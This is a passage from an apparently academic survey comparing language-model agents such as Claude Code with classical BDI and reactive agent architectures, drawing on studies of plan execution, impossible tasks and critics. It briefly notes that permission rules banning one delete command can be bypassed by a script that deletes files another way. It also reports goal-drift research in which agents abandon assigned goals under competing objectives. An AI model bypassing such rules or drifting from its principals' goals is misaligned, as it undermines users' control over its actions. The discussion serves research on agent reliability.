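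In a logic-based agent, every step of the proof follows from a rule, and the conclusion determines the action. Nothing checks a language model's reasoning this way. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation behind its answer. An engineer therefore can't reliably trace a language-model agent's bad action to a false fact or a bad rule.

Their experiment shows how often such reasoning loses track of the facts. They wrote 50 tasks in plain English, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. Each task had a hidden formal model in PDDL, a planning language descended from STRIPS, which a program used to check every action. When language models had to write out a complete plan, 46% to 64% of their plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompting method, included an action that was impossible at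 that point. A STRIPS planner doesn't make this mistake, because it checks each action's precondition against its list of facts.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers excluded models trained to reason at length, which earlier studies had found to be much better at planning but still unreliable on larger problems. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

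Language models also avoid some of the difficulties of logic-based agents. Nobody has to write an axiom that editing one file leaves the others unchanged, or translate an error message into formulas. A coding agent can call a theorem prover or a type checker to do the deduction, while the model decides when to use the tool and what to do with the result.

### Permission rules and stop conditions

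Claude Code's users can list the actions it may take freely, those that need approval and those it must never take. A ban overrides the other two lists. The program applies these rules in a fixed order of priority and without reasoning, much like Wooldridge's version of subsumption.

Permission rules respond to what the model proposes, whereas reactive rules respond to the state of the world. Permission rules can block an action or hold it for approval, but they can't start one. They work more like Ferguson's suppressor rules, which deleted a layer's command before the vehicle could carry it out. They are also easy to get around by accident, because a rule that bans the command for deleting files doesn't block a script that deletes them another way.

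Claude Code's hooks are closer to reactive behaviours. They are commands that the user sets to run at certain moments, such as a program that formats the file after every edit, and they run regardless of the model's reasoning.

A limit on the number of rounds is also a simple rule, but it needs a counter, so an agent that uses it is not purely reactive. The limit is crude because it stops an agent that is one step from finishing as well as one that is repeating the same steps.

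### Plans and intentions

In plan mode, Claude Code can read files but not edit them until the user approves a written plan. It can also keep a to-do list. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, treats such plans as the intentions of a BDI agent, the language-model agent's memory as the beliefs, and its goals and constraints as the desires.

Nowaczyk's example is an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent plans to fetch detailed temperature readings and run a simulation. If the simulated risk is above a set limit, it reduces the vehicle's power, a change it can later undo. The surrounding program checks each step, and if a check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person. Nowaczyk wants this program, which is ordinary code, to enforce a form of Bratman's commitment by keeping to an adopted plan unless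 something specific happens, such as new evidence or a failed precondition.

Without such code, a plan is only text in the context. In PRS, the interpreter takes the next step from a stack of intentions, but a language model that has read its own plan can do something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having three models write plans and then work in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in the context. On household tasks, web tasks and software repairs, the agents carried out all the checkable steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. On the household tasks, they did so for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but for 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

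These figures are rough because a program matched the actions to the steps, and its matches agreed only modestly with those of human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with each other. The measure also counts every departure from a plan as a failure, even if the agent had learned something that made the plan pointless.

The researchers then wrote programs that enforced a plan's structure. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems.

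| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan only in the context | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised between steps | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 |
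| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 |

Putting a plan in the context made little difference, but enforcing one helped the two weaker models a lot on software repairs. A plan that only the model reads lacks most of what Bratman expected of an intention, because it neither reliably leads to action nor rules out other options.

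The columns for fixed and revised plans also resemble the comparison between bold and cautious agents. In ALFWorld, revising the plan between steps helped all three models, probably because an agent has to open cupboards before it knows where anything is. On software repairs it helped DeepSeek slightly, but Qwen and Gemma did better when they stuck to their original plan. A weaker model may replace a good plan with a worse one, a risk that the Tileworld experiments left out because their agents always deliberated perfectly. The two kinds of agent also wrote plans of different lengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising.

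### Planners and workers

Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, which has its own context and reports back when finished. Oota and colleagues' planner similarly splits a task into subgoals, gives them to workers and combines the results. In both systems, goals go down and reports come up, as in a two-pass vertical design like InteRRaP.

Robot designers, though, added layers so that a fast program could act while a slow one was thinking. Planner and worker agents often run on the same model, so the worker reacts no faster than the planner. Dividing the work mainly reduces how much each agent has to read. A worker may read fifty files and return one paragraph, and only that paragraph is added to the planner's context. Systems that run quick checks, such as Claude Code's hooks, beneath a slow model are closer to Ferguson's or Gat's designs, as are the two-speed robot models.

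The planner and workers did best in every row of the table. But *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3 on open-ended data analysis, found that adding planning, memory or several cooperating agents mostly lowered scores compared with plain ReAct. Some of the more elaborate agents stopped too soon, while others reasoned too much or too little.

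Repeated attempts may also explain some of the gains from complicated designs. Oota and colleagues reached 91.8% on ALFWorld with DeepSeek by using a program that writes several plans, tries each one separately and picks the most promising attempt. Letting the planner and workers try up to three times gave 96.3%. Both methods require a task that the agent can restart, so they would suit editing a copy of a program better than sending a letter. When DeepSeek had to choose the type of plan itself, it completed 72% of tasks.

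### The dispute over the older designs

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Vicent Botti argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for work from the 1990s. He cites an IBM description of an "agentic" home, in which a central system coordinates agents for heating, lighting and appliances, and points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. He worries that newcomers who don't know the older literature will repeat its mistakes. But he accepts that language models have made a difference, because a hand-written BDI agent has a fixed library of plans, while a language model can break down an instruction that nobody anticipated.

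Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, want to bring back explicit beliefs, commitments and social norms. They imagine an agent that is asked to make an appointment with somebody who is unavailable, and books one with somebody else instead of trying another day. They think a BDI agent could better avoid such mistakes because it has an explicit goal to check its plans against and can work out when to give up. Asked to book a flight from Amsterdam to Paris, it would try every reasonable route and then stop, rather than book a connection through Rome.

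Language-model agents also lack the precise message types of older multi-agent systems. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, and your assistant asks the host's assistant whether it knows when the visitor will arrive. You don't want the host's assistant to ask the visitor. Those systems had different types of message for "tell me if you know" and "find out", but an agent that communicates in ordinary English may confuse the two.

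Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a traditional agent and using language models for particular parts, such as the practical details of a complex action, while the agent checks the result. This would limit the damage from an odd decision, but someone still has to write down the goals and the checks, the work that limited older agents. Dignum and Dignum support their case with examples rather than measurements.

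*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), which Wooldridge co-wrote, applies the three marks of an intelligent agent to language models. It accepts that they are reactive and proactive but argues that they lack social ability, because developers train them to answer users and not to deal with other agents that have their own goals. It cites a survey that attributed 37% of failures in groups of language-model agents to poor coordination. Even so, Wooldridge sounded enthusiastic in the abstract of a May 2026 lecture, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*. He wrote that language models had revived the field's old dream of cooperating experts, and that DeepMind's co-scientist was organised just as researchers had envisaged decades before.

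Arunkumar and colleagues, by contrast, call language-model agents a third paradigm, after symbolic agents and reinforcement learning. Symbolic agents depend on hand-written rules and reinforcement learners need training for each task, whereas a language model applies general knowledge to tasks it has never seen. *Contemporary Agent Technology* also describes a paradigm shift, but shares Botti's worry about reinventing the wheel. It points out that a language model does not permanently learn a new fact by being told it. If a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the current conversation, but its weights stay the same and the next user gets the old answer. McCarthy wanted his advice taker to improve by being told things. Language-model agents come close to this as long as the fact stays in the context or in a file they reload, but nothing guarantees that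 they will draw the right conclusions from it.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the agent. Botti is right that the loop, the stored state and the division into planners and workers are old. But the way the agent chooses its next action would have been new in 1999. The model doesn't derive the action by proof, follow a hand-written rule or look the action up in a plan library. The closest equivalent in the older theory is a learned policy that takes the whole history as its input.

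### Language models inside BDI agents

Some designers combine the two approaches by using a language model for one task inside a BDI agent. In ChatBDI (2025), the model translates a person's English into the formal messages that a BDI program can process, and translates the program's replies back into English. NatBDI (2024) uses plans written in English. A language model checks whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's context, and a learned policy chooses the action if no plan applies. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game of simple science experiments, the English plans made the agent more efficient than one that used machine learning alone.

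*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) describes BDIM-SE, an agent design that uses a language model to turn promises into formal commitments. If a team lead says "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", the agent records that the lead owes the coding agent a review within 24 hours once the pull request (a proposed change to the code) is submitted. It can then detect a broken promise and generate a remedy.

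In this example, the lead's 24 hours start when the lead speaks, but the recorded commitment seems to count them from the submission. If the code arrives a day late, the two deadlines will differ, and the agent will enforce the wrong one.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of explicit beliefs by keeping the language model and its loop the same and changing only the information available to the agent. Some agents could ask questions about a description of the current state, some could ask a program whether an action would be valid, and some could do both. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Agents with both aids did better than the plain agents and were more efficient. The experiment covers only the beliefs of a BDI agent, not its intentions.

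### Keeping goals and dropping them

A BDI agent is supposed to keep its intentions while they make sense and drop them when they don't. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether agents drop them by making ten of their 50 tasks impossible. In one they removed the only truck from the destination city, and in another they required a circular tower, with every block resting on another. The agents' instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

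The systems recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and they wrongly gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 attempts. By Rao and Georgeff's definitions this is close to blind commitment, because the systems rarely concluded that success was impossible. But most of the agents that acted step by step didn't persist for long. When they failed to recognise an impossible task, about nine in ten ended the run by trying an action that wasn't allowed. Reasoning models, a newer type, may do better, though in an earlier study one of them, o1-preview (2024), recognised only 27% of impossible block-stacking problems.

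The researchers compare their agents with Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, because their own agents seldom checked the state of the world. Only 7.3% of their actions came after a fresh look at it. The comparison is only partly right, since a bold agent first makes a complete plan, while these agents mostly committed to one action at a time. They did worse than models that wrote a full plan in advance: the best agent solved 16 of the 40 solvable tasks, and the best model with a full plan solved 31. The environment does not explain this gap, since an agent could always have read the task, written a full plan and carried it out. Nothing in these tasks changed except through the agent's own actions, and the Tileworld results favour boldness in such a world. The agents did badly because their beliefs were wrong.

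The researchers also added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. The critic made the agent more cautious, but on solvable tasks the share of runs that ended in a forbidden action hardly changed, at 66% with the critic and 67% without it. The share that ran out of time rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic had only the information the agent already had, so it used up time without adding any. The researchers suggest using a separate program to check each action instead, which is possible wherever somebody can write down the rules.

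Agents can also let go of a goal too easily. Rauno Arike and colleagues studied this "goal drift" in 2025 by giving agents an explicit goal and exposing them to competing objectives while they worked. The best agent, built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context as it got longer. This differs from open-minded commitment, because nobody had withdrawn the goal, which had only become a small part of a long text.

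A designer can counter drift by repeating the goal at the end of the context in every round. This would make the agent more committed, but it would also keep reminding the agent of the goal even when the goal is impossible, and the agent is already bad at noticing when to stop. The program therefore needs a separate test for giving up, as Cohen and Levesque's household robot needed one when its owner said "never mind".
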